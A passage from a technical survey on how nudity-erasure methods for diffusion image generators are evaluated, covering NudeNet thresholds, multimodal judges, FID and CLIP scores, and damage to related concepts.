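| *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, most red-team sets | 0.45 | Breasts of both sexes, buttocks, genitals, anus |
| Li and colleagues, *Beyond Text Prompts* | 0.6 | The same, plus feet, armpits and bellies |
| Kim and colleagues, PAIR | 0.7 | Female breasts, genitals, anus |

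The rule in *Beyond Text Prompts* counts a fully dressed person with bare feet as nudity, while PAIR's rule doesn't count a bare-chested man or bare buttocks.

Even one paper may use several rules. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* uses an older version of NudeNet with four labels for Ring-A-Bell, and a newer version with six labels for its other red-team tests. Its threshold is 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for Flux. Each choice follows an earlier paper's protocol, so the methods are comparable within a table but not across tables.

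The third choice is whether to count images or exposed body parts. Gandikota and colleagues counted images with at least one exposed part, whereas Lu and colleagues counted the parts. A full-length nude with raised arms is one image, but it can add two armpits, two breasts, a belly and two feet to a count of parts. If an edit only crops that figure at the waist, the number of parts falls while the number of nude images stays the same.

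The two published baselines for Stable Diffusion 1.4 seem inconsistent. Using all the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues found 796 images with exposed body parts, while Lu and colleagues found only 743 exposed body parts, even though every such image must contain at least one. The most likely explanation is that Gandikota and colleagues used a lower detection threshold, though a different version of NudeNet could have the same effect.

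### Recounting MACE's table

Lu and colleagues published their detections by body part, so readers can see how much the choice of labels matters. The table regroups their figures.

| Model | All detections | Armpits, bellies, feet | Male breasts | Female breasts, buttocks, genitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 743 | 381 | 42 | 320 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 586 | 324 | 57 | 205 |
| SLD Medium | 212 | 140 | 26 | 46 |
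| UCE | 182 | 120 | 11 | 51 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 81 | 8 | 34 |
| MACE | 111 | 75 | 9 | 27 |

More than half of the original model's detections are armpits, bellies and feet. UCE has fewer total detections than Safe Latent Diffusion at its Medium setting (182 against 212), but more in the last column (51 against 46). A gap of five detections, from one image per prompt, could easily be chance, so the recount removes the evidence that UCE is better without establishing that Safe Latent Diffusion is.

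MACE ranks first on both counts. It removed 85% of all detections and 92% of those in the narrower count in the last column. The difference is largely due to feet, which account for 39 of its 111 remaining detections. Lu and colleagues used "a person wearing clothes" as the anchor, and a clothed person can still be barefoot.

NudeNet labels seven of MACE's remaining 27 detections as male genitalia, the same number as in the original model's images, but it often applies this label wrongly. Without the male genitalia label, the last column would be 20 for MACE, 32 for ESD-u and 313 for the original model.

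The same recount gives a much starker result for the autoregressive image generator in *ScaleErasure*. UCE reduced the total on I2P from 1,042 detections to 646, but nearly all of the drop came from armpits, which fell from 485 to 104. Detections of female breasts, buttocks and genitals rose from 303 to 344. Safe Latent Diffusion at Medium had a higher total than UCE, 744, but only 201 detections of these more explicit parts. This time the gap between the two methods is far too large to be chance, and a reader who saw only the totals would prefer the wrong one. UCE wasn't designed for such a model, so the figures are better evidence that totals can mislead than that UCE works badly.

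### Q16, and counting only genitalia

At the other extreme, Schramowski and colleagues evaluated Safe Latent Diffusion using NudeNet only for exposed genitalia and Q16 for everything else. In Lu and colleagues' run, NudeNet detected genitalia 25 times in the original model's images, so a genitalia-only rule would have flagged at most 25 images, or 0.5%. Schramowski and colleagues' combined measure flagged 39% of theirs. The two studies used different thresholds and images, but Q16 must have produced nearly all of those flags.

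Q16 compares CLIP's encoding of an image with learned prompts that represent inappropriate and harmless content. It has no separate category for nudity, so an image may score high because it shows blood or a weapon. The Q16 results in papers on nudity are therefore weak evidence about nudity in particular, since an erased model would also score better if it drew fewer knives.

Later papers mostly keep the two separate. Kim and colleagues' 2023 paper on self-distillation separately reports the share of nude images, measured with NudeNet, and the share of inappropriate images, measured with Q16. Kil and colleagues applied Q16, at a threshold of 0.7, only to concepts other than nudity, and *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* uses it only for violence and blood.

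### What NudeNet gets wrong

NudeNet reports nudity in many pictures that contain none. *TEA* erases nudity from Flux and then examines the images that NudeNet still flags. The people in its examples are clothed, and the detections fall on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. Xiang and colleagues found that the false detections for VisualErase included armour, puppets, abstract textures and patches of blur.

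It also misses real nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual check of a "Nude Detector", most likely NudeNet, on images chosen because their nudity was easy to see. The detector counted as correct if it found at least one exposed element in a nude image, but it succeeded in only 68% to 73% of cases.

In the PAIR paper, Kim and colleagues cite recent studies that found NudeNet less reliable on synthetic images. Art is also hard to classify, and many I2P prompts ask for paintings or digital illustrations. Chen and colleagues found that people and classifiers often disagreed about abstract, artistic or badly generated pictures. Some images, such as a half-formed torso in the style of an oil painting, may have no correct label.

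These errors don't cancel out when a model is compared before and after erasure. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images are nude, and that a detector flags 80% of the nude images and 10% of the others. It flags 240 + 70 = 310 images. An edit then reduces the number of nude images to 15, a 95% reduction. The detector now flags 12 of these and about 98 of the other 985, or about 110 in all, so the measured reduction is only 64%. The false positives cause this gap, because they remain after the nude images are removed. Misses alone wouldn't change the measured reduction, since the detector misses the same share of nude images both times. The more nudity a method removes, the more its score depends on the detector's false positives.

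### Four classifiers against human labels

Chen and colleagues compared four automatic classifiers with the human labels in their benchmark:

- **NudeNet** detects exposed body parts and has no labels for their other two themes, violence and horror.
- **CLIP** assigns each image to the closest of four descriptions: nudity, violence, horror or a safe image. An image that is both nude and horrific can get only one label.
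- **MHSC**, a "multi-head" safety classifier, adds a small trained network for each theme to CLIP's image encoder. It needs labelled training images.
- **VQA**, a visual question-answering model, receives the image with a yes-or-no question about whether it shows certain things. The image counts if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5.

They chose the question-answering model because it was accurate and because they could change what it looks for just by changing the question. It found 95% of the images that people had labelled as horror, compared with 48% for CLIP and 16% for MHSC.

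NudeNet agreed with the human label for nudity in 81.8% of cases. Only 16% of the images in the benchmark's four prompt sets contained nudity, so on that mix a program that never reported nudity would be right 84% of the time. The classifiers seem to have been tested on a somewhat different mix, since the published scores for horror are consistent with each other only if about 29% of the test images showed horror, compared with 21.5% across the four sets. The accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that NudeNet detects four fifths of the images that contain nudity.

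The question-answering model is also biased. Across all four sets, it found about a third more nude images than the annotators did. The published erasure proportions imply that it found nudity in 986 of the original model's I2P images, whereas the annotators found it in about 730. If both counts refer to the same images, at least a quarter of the model's detections contradict the human labels. Chen and colleagues describe the model as more sensitive, but the wording of their question may partly explain the difference. Its keywords for nudity are "nudity", "sex", "seductive" and "genitalia", so the model could well answer "yes" for a fully clothed person in a seductive pose.

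### Asking a multimodal model

Despite such problems, several recent papers use a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, to answer a question about the image. Such a model can use the whole scene, so it is more likely to distinguish a bare shoulder from a nude. Lee and colleagues and the PAIR team both added a multimodal model to their tests because of NudeNet's weaknesses, but kept NudeNet so that readers could compare their results with older ones.

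The choice of detector can change a result greatly. *TEA* scores the same Flux images with NudeNet and with LlavaGuard, a multimodal model built to moderate images. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet found nudity in 67.9% of the original model's images and 12.2% of the erased model's, a reduction of 82%. LlavaGuard rated 11.5% and 0.3% as unsafe, a reduction of 97%. LlavaGuard may overlook milder nudity, so the true reduction could lie between the two, but the difference is in the direction that false detections by NudeNet would produce.

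NudeNet figures differ between papers even for the unedited model. Lee and colleagues found nudity in 25.4% of Flux's images on MMA-Diffusion, while *TEA* reports 67.9%. The two teams may have used different MMA-Diffusion prompts or counted different NudeNet labels as nudity.

### VisualErase's judging rule

Xiang and colleagues wanted to count an image as nude only if it shows recognisable explicit anatomy, which they define as female breasts or nipples, genitalia, the anus or bare buttocks. Bare skin, a man's chest, underwear and suggestive poses don't count, and neither does anatomy hidden by clothing, cropping or strong blur.

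Their rule combines LlavaGuard with NudeNet. LlavaGuard answers two questions, one about whether such anatomy is visible and one about whether the composition as a whole is a nude. For each question, the margin $m$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". With $s$ for NudeNet's highest confidence in any of the relevant parts, an image counts as nude if

$$m_{\text{anat}} \ge 1.0 \quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{comp}} \ge 1.64 \quad\text{and}\quad (m_{\text{anat}} \ge 2.5 \;\text{ or }\; s \ge 0.70)$$

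The margins are log odds, so a margin of 1.0 means that "yes" is 2.7 times as probable as "no", 1.64 means about five times and 2.5 about twelve times. An image with margins of 1.8 and 2.0 passes the first two conditions but needs support from NudeNet to count. If its anatomy margin were 3.0, it would count regardless of NudeNet. A NudeNet detection alone is never enough, so the puppets and the armour are not counted.

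Xiang and colleagues chose the thresholds using 83 images that people had labelled without knowing which model had made them. On these images, the rule found 15 of the 19 nudes and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. They chose to accept some misses in exchange for fewer false detections. A rule tends to do better on the images used to tune it, so these results may overstate its accuracy. With only 19 nudes in the set, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 94%.

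They then judged the same models by their rule and by NudeNet alone at a threshold of 0.45. The table gives the percentage of cases counted as nudity under each method for ordinary prompts, the red-team search tool UnlearnDiffAtk and the text-free probe TINA+.

| Model | Ordinary: NudeNet | Ordinary: rule | UnlearnDiffAtk: NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk: rule | TINA+: NudeNet | TINA+: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
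| Original | 94.1 | 35.6 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 21.2 | 2.5 | 76.1 | 5.6 | 86.4 | 39.0 |
| MACE | 10.2 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 7.7 | 93.2 | 43.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 44.9 |
| STEREO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 1.7 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

MACE's measured resistance to UnlearnDiffAtk depends almost entirely on whether nudity is counted with NudeNet or with the rule. With NudeNet, the attack succeeds in four cases out of five, so MACE hardly protects against it. With the rule, MACE prevents about four fifths of the nudity that the original model produces. Under the same attack, VisualErase does worse than AdvUnlearn and STEREO when measured with NudeNet, but as well as or better than both when measured with the rule.

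The TINA+ results are more robust. Under both judges, VisualErase is far ahead and the other methods barely reduce what the probe recovers. The claim that VisualErase reduces recovery to zero is less certain, because NudeNet still flags 19.5% of cases. Xiang and colleagues attribute all of these to false detections.

NudeNet surely overcounts here, but the rule probably undercounts. The rule found nudity in 35.6% of the original model's cases on ordinary prompts. If it missed nudes as often as it did in the 83 labelled images, the true figure would be about 45%, less than half of NudeNet's 94.1%. Some of the remaining gap comes from male chests, which only NudeNet's labels include. The rule may also miss more than it did on its tuning images, and nobody has tested it on a fresh set.

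A search tool can increase the disagreement between NudeNet alone and the stricter rule. If the tool stops as soon as NudeNet detects nudity, it will sometimes stop at an image of a puppet or a blur. That image counts as a success under NudeNet alone and a failure under the stricter rule, although a longer search might have found a real nude. A fair test of the stricter rule would apply it during the search as well as afterwards.

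### When there is no person left to judge

Xiang and colleagues' rule counts VisualErase's censor-like blurs as successes. That is right for measuring whether the user sees nudity, but a blur is less helpful to a user who asked for a portrait. The same problem arises with the landscapes that UCE may draw for the word "nudity", because NudeNet finds no exposed parts in them.

Three-way scoring separates these outcomes by having the multimodal model label each image as nudity, a recognisable person without nudity, or no recognisable person. Suppose 100 prompts each ask for a person. One erased model produces 5 nudes, 90 clothed people and 5 images without a recognisable person, and another produces 2, 38 and 60. The second model would score better if only nudity were counted, even though most of its images show no recognisable person.

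An image in the third group is a failure only if the prompt called for a person, so the scoring works best on prompts that clearly do. The scoring also needs a rule for images that fall between groups, such as a clothed figure with a blurred face. The results can be checked against human judgements, and Kil and colleagues studied how well their automatic judge agreed with people. They caution that when two judges rank methods differently, the rankings alone don't show which judge is right about a particular image.

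## FID and CLIP score on COCO prompts as measures of image quality

A count of nude images measures how much of the target concept remains, but not how the edit affected images of unrelated subjects such as kitchens, dogs and buses. To check this, most teams generate one image for each of 10,000 or 30,000 COCO captions, usually from the validation set, and then compute FID and the CLIP score.

### How FID works

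To compute FID, researchers pass every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They keep the 2,048 numbers that the network produces just before its final decision. For each group of images they calculate the mean $\mu$ of these numbers and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The distance between the two groups is

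$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

When each image is described by one number, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

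FID does not measure whether each image matches its caption. If a model drew a pizza for every caption about a dog and a dog for every caption about a pizza, FID would hardly change, as long as both kinds of caption were equally common. This is why papers also report the CLIP score.

### The CLIP score and its scales

CLIP encodes the image as a vector $I$ and the caption as a vector $T$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100 and then averaged over all captions:

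$$\text{CLIP score} = 100 \cdot \frac{I \cdot T}{\lVert I\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}$$

Published CLIP scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 look very different. Lu and colleagues report 31.34, which is a cosine of about 0.31. Kil and colleagues leave out the factor of 100 and report 0.268. Schramowski and colleagues report a distance of 0.75, probably one minus the cosine, which would make the cosine 0.25. The remaining spread from 0.25 to 0.31 most likely comes from different versions of CLIP, since each version has its own typical range. Gandikota and colleagues report 0.1592, which is far below the other scores, so they must have used yet another version or a different calculation.

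No constant factor converts one scale into another. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-u lowered the score by 0.4% (from 0.1592 to 0.1585), while Lu and colleagues found a drop of 3.6% (from 31.34 to 30.21). Rounding can also hide a change. Schramowski and colleagues give the distance to two decimals, and it rises from 0.75 to 0.76 at their two strongest settings. A step of 0.01 corresponds to one point on Lu and colleagues' scale, which is almost as large as the 1.13-point drop they measured for ESD-u.

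A higher CLIP score doesn't mean a more realistic picture. Gandikota and colleagues also scored the real COCO photographs, which got 0.1561, lower than any of the models in the same test. The gap between the photographs and the original model is more than four times the gap between the original model and ESD-u. Guidance is a likely reason the photographs score lower, because it exaggerates whatever the prompt adds to an image, so generated pictures show the contents of their captions more plainly than photographs do. A lower score after erasure may mean that the model left out an object the caption mentions, or only that its images exaggerate the caption's contents less.

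### One method, several values

FID also depends on the setup. The table shows the values that four teams published for models edited or steered to avoid nudity or inappropriate content in general. The first three teams measured the distance from real photographs, whereas Kil and colleagues measured it from the original model's images. The ESD figures from the Gandikota and Lu teams are for ESD-u.

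| Model | Schramowski and colleagues | Gandikota and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Kil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.43 | 14.50 | 14.04 | – |
| SLD Medium | 16.90 | 18.71 | 16.34 | 12.26 |
| SLD Max | 18.76 | 25.29 | – | 18.46 |
| ESD | – | 13.68 | 15.10 | 4.91 |
| UCE | – | – | 14.07 | 11.45 |

Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting had an FID of 18.76 in the paper that introduced it and 25.29 in the paper that introduced ESD. Teams can use different captions, reference photographs or methods of shrinking images for Inception, but such differences would normally change the original model's FID too, and its two values differ by less than half a point. The gap more likely comes from how each team ran Safe Latent Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues, who developed ESD, write that they replaced Safe Latent Diffusion's default list of terms with the concept they wanted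 to erase, which may have changed the result.

In their main table, Gandikota and colleagues printed the lower FID values from the Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) paper and put the values from their own run of SLD in a footnote. This choice favors SLD and affects the ranking. ESD-u at strength 3 had an FID of 17.27, which is worse than the published 16.90 for SLD Medium but better than the 18.71 from their own run.

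ESD-u at strength 1 had a better FID than the original model in Gandikota and colleagues' test, but a worse one in Lu and colleagues' test. Lu and colleagues remark that fine-tuning of this kind often has no consistent effect on FID or the CLIP score.

The last column of the table instead measures how far the edited model's images are from the original model's. If both models start from the same noise and the edit changes nothing, this distance is exactly zero, whereas the distance from photographs is still about 14, so the values in this column are usually much smaller. Gong and colleagues also compared against the original model's images, and their values for UCE and ESD-u were both below 4.

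The two kinds of FID can disagree, because two sets of images can be equally far from the photographs and still differ a great deal from each other. Lu and colleagues measured almost the same distance from the photographs for UCE (14.07) and the original model (14.04), but Kil and colleagues measured a distance of 11.45 between UCE's images and the original model's.

UCE's score of 11.45 is hard to explain. It puts UCE further from the original model than ESD, the opposite of what Gong and colleagues found. In the study that reported 11.45, UCE also removed almost no nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts (49.4% of its images showed full nudity, compared with 50.6% for the original model), so the settings probably didn't suit it. Safe Latent Diffusion's Weak setting scored 11.09, although it is meant to change images only slightly. Part of these distances may come from the software, since a different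 sampling procedure would change every image even without erasure.

### Why FID can improve after erasure

FID, for which lower is better, improved with ESD-u when Gandikota and colleagues tested their method, and fell from 14.04 to 13.42 with MACE. This is surprising, because removing part of what a model can draw would not normally make its everyday pictures more realistic. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that FID improved because COCO lacks nudity, but the original model would then have to draw a noticeable number of nudes for captions about everyday scenes, which seems unlikely. Their explanation also doesn't account for why ESD-u worsened FID when Lu and colleagues tested it.

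A more plausible explanation is that some edits weaken the influence of the prompt in general. Strong guidance reduces the variety among images, and FID compares the variety of the two groups as well as their averages. Ho and Salimans got their best FID values with very little guidance, far below Stable Diffusion's usual scale of 7.5. An edit that makes the model respond less to its prompts could therefore lower FID much as reducing guidance does, and the CLIP score would fall too.

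This fits MACE, whose CLIP score fell by almost two points. In the same test, the only other method with a lower FID than the original model was Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method. Its FID was 13.52, and its CLIP score also fell, to 30.39. The pattern doesn't always hold, since ESD-u and Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the CLIP score while FID got worse. But it suggests that MACE's better FID may be a side effect of damage.

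The results for Semantic Surgery are similar. Xiong and colleagues report an FID of 12.2 after removing nudity, compared with 14.04 for the original model, and say that general image quality improved. The CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.75. Their method is supposed to leave a prompt unchanged unless it detects the target concept, so on COCO captions it should reproduce nearly all of the original model's images, and FID should hardly change. If FID did fall by almost two points, the method must have changed many harmless images. The difference may also come partly from the setup, because the FID and CLIP values that Xiong and colleagues list for the original model and several other methods are identical to those published by Lu and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues probably copied those values and measured only their own method.

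In their test on 100 artists' styles, Xiong and colleagues interpret FID the other way round. Their method scored 14.04, the same as the original model, and they describe this as no degradation, in contrast to MACE's 12.71. This is the better way to read FID when the aim is to leave ordinary images unchanged, because a move in either direction means that something has changed. By the same standard, the 12.2 in the nudity test suggests that ordinary images changed.

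The one-dimensional example shows how damage can lower FID. The generated images had a mean of 0.3 and the photographs a mean of 0. Suppose an edit ruins 1% of the generated images, lowering the value of each by 3. The mean falls to 0.27, which is closer to that of the photographs, and the standard deviation rises from 1.2 to about 1.24. The distance falls slightly, from 0.130 to 0.129. If the same damage had raised each value by 3, the distance would have increased to 0.165.

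### What COCO captions rarely mention

Erasing nudity is most likely to damage images of closely related subjects. COCO includes some of these, such as surfers and people on beaches, but hardly any life-drawing classes, breastfeeding mothers or medical illustrations. If 30 of the 30,000 captions described such subjects, and the edit lowered their CLIP scores from 31 to 20, the average would fall by 0.011, which is too little to notice in a table.

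Kil and colleagues found that RECE, which repeats UCE's edit, produced no recognisable person in 45.6% of its images for Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 3.8% for both UCE and the original model. On COCO captions, however, RECE had a slightly better FID than UCE (10.33 against 11.45). Its CLIP score was lower than UCE's (0.255 against 0.269), but Safe Latent Diffusion at Max scored even lower (0.244) and lost the person in only 11.4% of the Ring-A-Bell images. A developer could not have learned from either COCO score that RECE often fails to draw a person when a prompt comes close to nudity.

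The CLIP score can miss damage that a direct test finds, even for ordinary objects. This happened in the ESD paper when the strength of the erasure was raised from 1 to 3.

### Weaknesses of FID in general

Research on image generators outside concept erasure has found further problems with FID, including its dependence on the number of images. Two random samples from the same source differ by chance in their mean and covariance, and because the formula squares these differences, they add to the distance instead of cancelling out. The covariance alone has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate from 10,000 or 30,000 images. FID therefore tends to be higher with fewer images, and a value based on 10,000 captions isn't comparable with one based on 30,000. Chong and Forsyth (2020), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them*, showed that the size of this error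 also depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

Another weakness of FID is its reliance on the Inception network, whose 1,000 training categories include over a hundred breeds of dog but only a handful of kinds of people, such as a scuba diver and a bridegroom. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that FID for portraits depends heavily on objects from ImageNet's categories, which are often outside the face. They also lowered FID considerably, without making the images look better, by selecting generated images whose mix of predicted categories matched that of the real images. This matters for nudity erasure because much of the likely damage is to human figures, for which Inception has had little training.

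FID can also conflict with human judgment. In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues describe a case in which human raters clearly preferred the images from one version of a model, but the other version had the better FID. Safe Latent Diffusion may be a milder case. Its FID worsened at every setting, even at Weak, where it rose from 14.43 to 15.81, but raters did not find the guided images noticeably worse. The comparison is only suggestive, because Schramowski and colleagues computed FID on COCO captions but showed the raters images for DrawBench prompts.

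### Alternatives

Jayasumana and colleagues propose a replacement called CMMD, which encodes images with CLIP instead of Inception. It compares the two groups through the similarity $k$ of pairs of images, which is 1 for identical encodings and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two photographs, and $y$ and $y'$ are two generated images. If the average similarity is 0.6 among photographs, 0.7 among generated images and 0.6 across the two groups, the result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.1. CMMD doesn't assume that the features follow a normal distribution, and it has an estimator without FID's sample-size error, so it works with fewer images. But like FID, it compares whole groups, so it can miss harm that is limited to images of a few subjects.

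LPIPS, which "Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" uses, suits erasure better because it compares the images generated before and after erasure for each caption, so researchers can look up which captions' images changed most. Its drawback is that it measures change of any kind, so it increases whether the new image shows a different but equally good dog or a badly drawn one.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained ImageReward to predict image quality directly, using about 137,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two images for a prompt. It can detect a badly drawn hand that hardly affects the CLIP score. However, because it was trained on people's preferences, an edit that made every picture prettier could score well even though it had changed them all.

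User studies don't rely on a model's judgement, and they can be inexpensive. For their DrawBench study, Schramowski and colleagues paid workers $0.70 for 25 comparisons, so the 6,000 judgements on image quality cost about $170 per setting, before any platform fees. Workers earned only about $5 an hour, but most research groups could afford the study even at three times that pay. The result still depends on the prompts, and a study that used prompts about pets and furniture would miss the same damage that COCO prompts miss.

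### Reading a published score

FID and CLIP score reliably reveal a general collapse. When UCE erased 100 artists' styles in Lu and colleagues' test, its FID rose to 77.72 and its CLIP score fell to 19.17, values too extreme for any plausible difference in setup to explain. These values also help in judging smaller drops. Erasing nudity with MACE lowered the CLIP score by 1.93 points, about a sixth of the drop from the original model to the collapsed UCE model. That is too large to dismiss as chance, because the score is averaged over 30,000 images.

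Scores close to the original model's are harder to interpret, because a method can get them by doing very little. In the same nudity test, Concept Ablation had an FID of 14.13 and a CLIP score of 31.37, both almost the same as the original model's, but by NudeNet's count it had not reduced nudity at all. The scores are useful only alongside a measure of how much nudity the method removed, preferably from the same run and with the same settings.

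Lu and colleagues consider FID and the CLIP score acceptable as long as they stay "within a reasonable range", but they don't say where that range ends. When the differences are small, good scores support the claim that the edit has not broadly damaged everyday images. They don't justify ranking a method with an FID of 13.4 above one with 14.1, or assuming that the model still draws swimmers, statues and nursing mothers as it did before. A developer who cares about those subjects has to generate images of them and inspect the results.

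## Damage to nearby concepts

Erasing a concept tends to do the most harm to similar concepts. Removing one painter's style, for example, can alter another's. The concepts closest to nudity are people in general, bare arms and feet, swimwear, medical images and classical art. The text encoder gives related words similar vectors, so an edit that changes the response to "nudity" can also change the response to "bikini" or "bare feet". The same U-Net weights also help to draw features that nudes and swimmers share, such as skin, shoulders and the outline of a torso. A marble statue may have the same body shape as the person in an explicit photograph, so little except the material and the setting distinguishes the two images.

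Erasing a concept can damage others that have no obvious link to it. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then generated ten photos of a banana with each model. The original model produced a banana in eight of them, the UCE-edited model in six, and the ESD-edited model in two. In their example from MACE, the banana was the wrong colour, as if yellow had been erased along with Pikachu. Colour can't be the whole explanation, because ESD also halved the number of recognisable bunnies, yet the model still produced a yellow bird eight times out of ten. Small differences between these counts are unreliable because each model generated only ten images per word.

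### Ten erased objects

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised object classes. They trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, and generated 500 images of every class with each model. An image counted as correct if a ResNet-50 classifier ranked the right class first among 1,000. The table shows the average and the results for five of the ten models, in percent.

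| Erased class | Erased class recognised: before | After | Other nine classes recognised: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 | 76.1 | 65.6 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but visibly distorted other objects. Erasing the church did the least damage but was also the least effective. The golf ball doesn't fit this trade-off, since ESD erased it almost as thoroughly as the French horn with less than half the damage to the other classes. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from how well the erasure worked.

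ESD sometimes removed only a concept's most distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches and the ribs of parachutes. A classifier may then fail to recognise an object that a person would still identify.

The ten classes have little in common, so the test measures damage to fairly distant concepts. Erasing nudity at the same strength lowered accuracy on these classes by only 7%. But none of the classes is a kind of person, and an edit for nudity should do the most harm to images of people.

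### Bare feet and bare bellies

Chen and colleagues looked for such harm in the body parts that remain after erasure. Their genital ratio difference (GRD) compares two erasure proportions, both based on NudeNet's detections:

$$\text{GRD} = \text{EP}_{\text{genital}} - \text{EP}_{\text{other}}$$

The first group includes breasts, buttocks and genitalia, and the second includes feet, armpits and bellies. If a method removes 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, its GRD is 20 percentage points. A high value means the method concentrates on the explicit parts, and a negative value means it removes a larger share of the harmless ones.

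| Method | GRD (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SLD Medium | 12.0 |
| ESD-x | 10.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.1 |
| SPM | 6.2 |
| SLD Strong | 6.0 |
| SLD Max | 3.8 |
| MACE | 3.5 |
| UCE | 3.4 |
| ESD-u | −0.3 |
| SalUn | −6.4 |

Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting probably does best because it tends to put people in bikinis, which cover the explicit parts and leave the belly and feet bare. The stronger settings add more clothing, so they score lower. Chen and colleagues attribute SalUn's result to its training on unsafe images, from which it learns to associate the whole human body with nudity and suppress all of it.

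GRD is a doubtful measure of damage, though. When a model draws a dress instead of a nude, the bare belly disappears too, and most developers would be happy with that picture. The score also shrinks as removal approaches 100% for both groups, and a model that changed nothing would score zero, which is higher than ESD-u's score. SPM scored slightly higher than SLD Strong, although in the same benchmark SPM removed less than a tenth of the nude I2P images and SLD Strong removed about nine tenths. SalUn's negative score is more informative, because sensible clothing would not cover the feet more often than the genitals.

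### Similar objects and unrelated ones

Two benchmarks measure damage on the same 79 everyday objects from COCO, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, EMMA, by Wei and colleagues, measures damage to similar concepts separately from damage to others. After each erasure, it tests the model on the five objects that ChatGPT identified as most similar to the target and on 15 randomly chosen objects, with 30 images per prompt. If the target is "cat", for example, "dog" may be one of the similar objects and "bicycle" one of the random ones.

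*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), which arranges objects in a hierarchy. The 11 broad classes at the top, such as "vehicle", contain objects such as "car", which in turn contain versions such as "small red wooden car". Each prompt can specify one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave any of them out. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all, with four images for each prompt. An erasure should remove the target and everything below it in the hierarchy, and leave everything else intact.

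The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the concept that the model should have kept.

| Model | EMMA, random objects | EMMA, similar objects | SEE, everything to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.4 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 66.9 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 55.5 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 53.9 |

In EMMA, UCE loses one percentage point on random objects and more than eight on ones similar to the target. The original model does equally well on both groups, so the gap after erasure comes from the edits. Saha and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower for concepts closer to the target. In one of their examples, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods they show left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

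The two benchmarks agree on the ranking but not on the amount of damage. One likely reason is that nearly all of SEE's prompts specify a size, colour or material, and SEE counts a white bus as a failure if the prompt asked for a red one. The model may therefore still draw most objects but follow their descriptions less well. The ESD figure in SEE also needs some caution, because Saha and colleagues write in their limitations that they left out methods based on fine-tuning, yet their tables include ESD, SPM and AdvUnlearn, which all use fine-tuning.

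Some of the apparent damage to nearby concepts may come from classifiers failing to recognise objects that are in the images. In the supplement to EMMA, Wei and colleagues compared their object classifier's labels with hand-assigned labels. The overlap was 97% for the original model's images and averaged 68% for images from MACE, UCE and ESD. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the erased models also received indirect prompts.

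An edit can damage a sibling of its target in SEE's hierarchy, such as the blue chair, and still leave the target's own subclasses almost untouched. After "vehicle" was erased with each of the six methods, the edited models still produced a recognisable vehicle in 92% to 95% of images when the prompt named a particular kind, compared with 96% for the original model.

### The words closest to unsafe content

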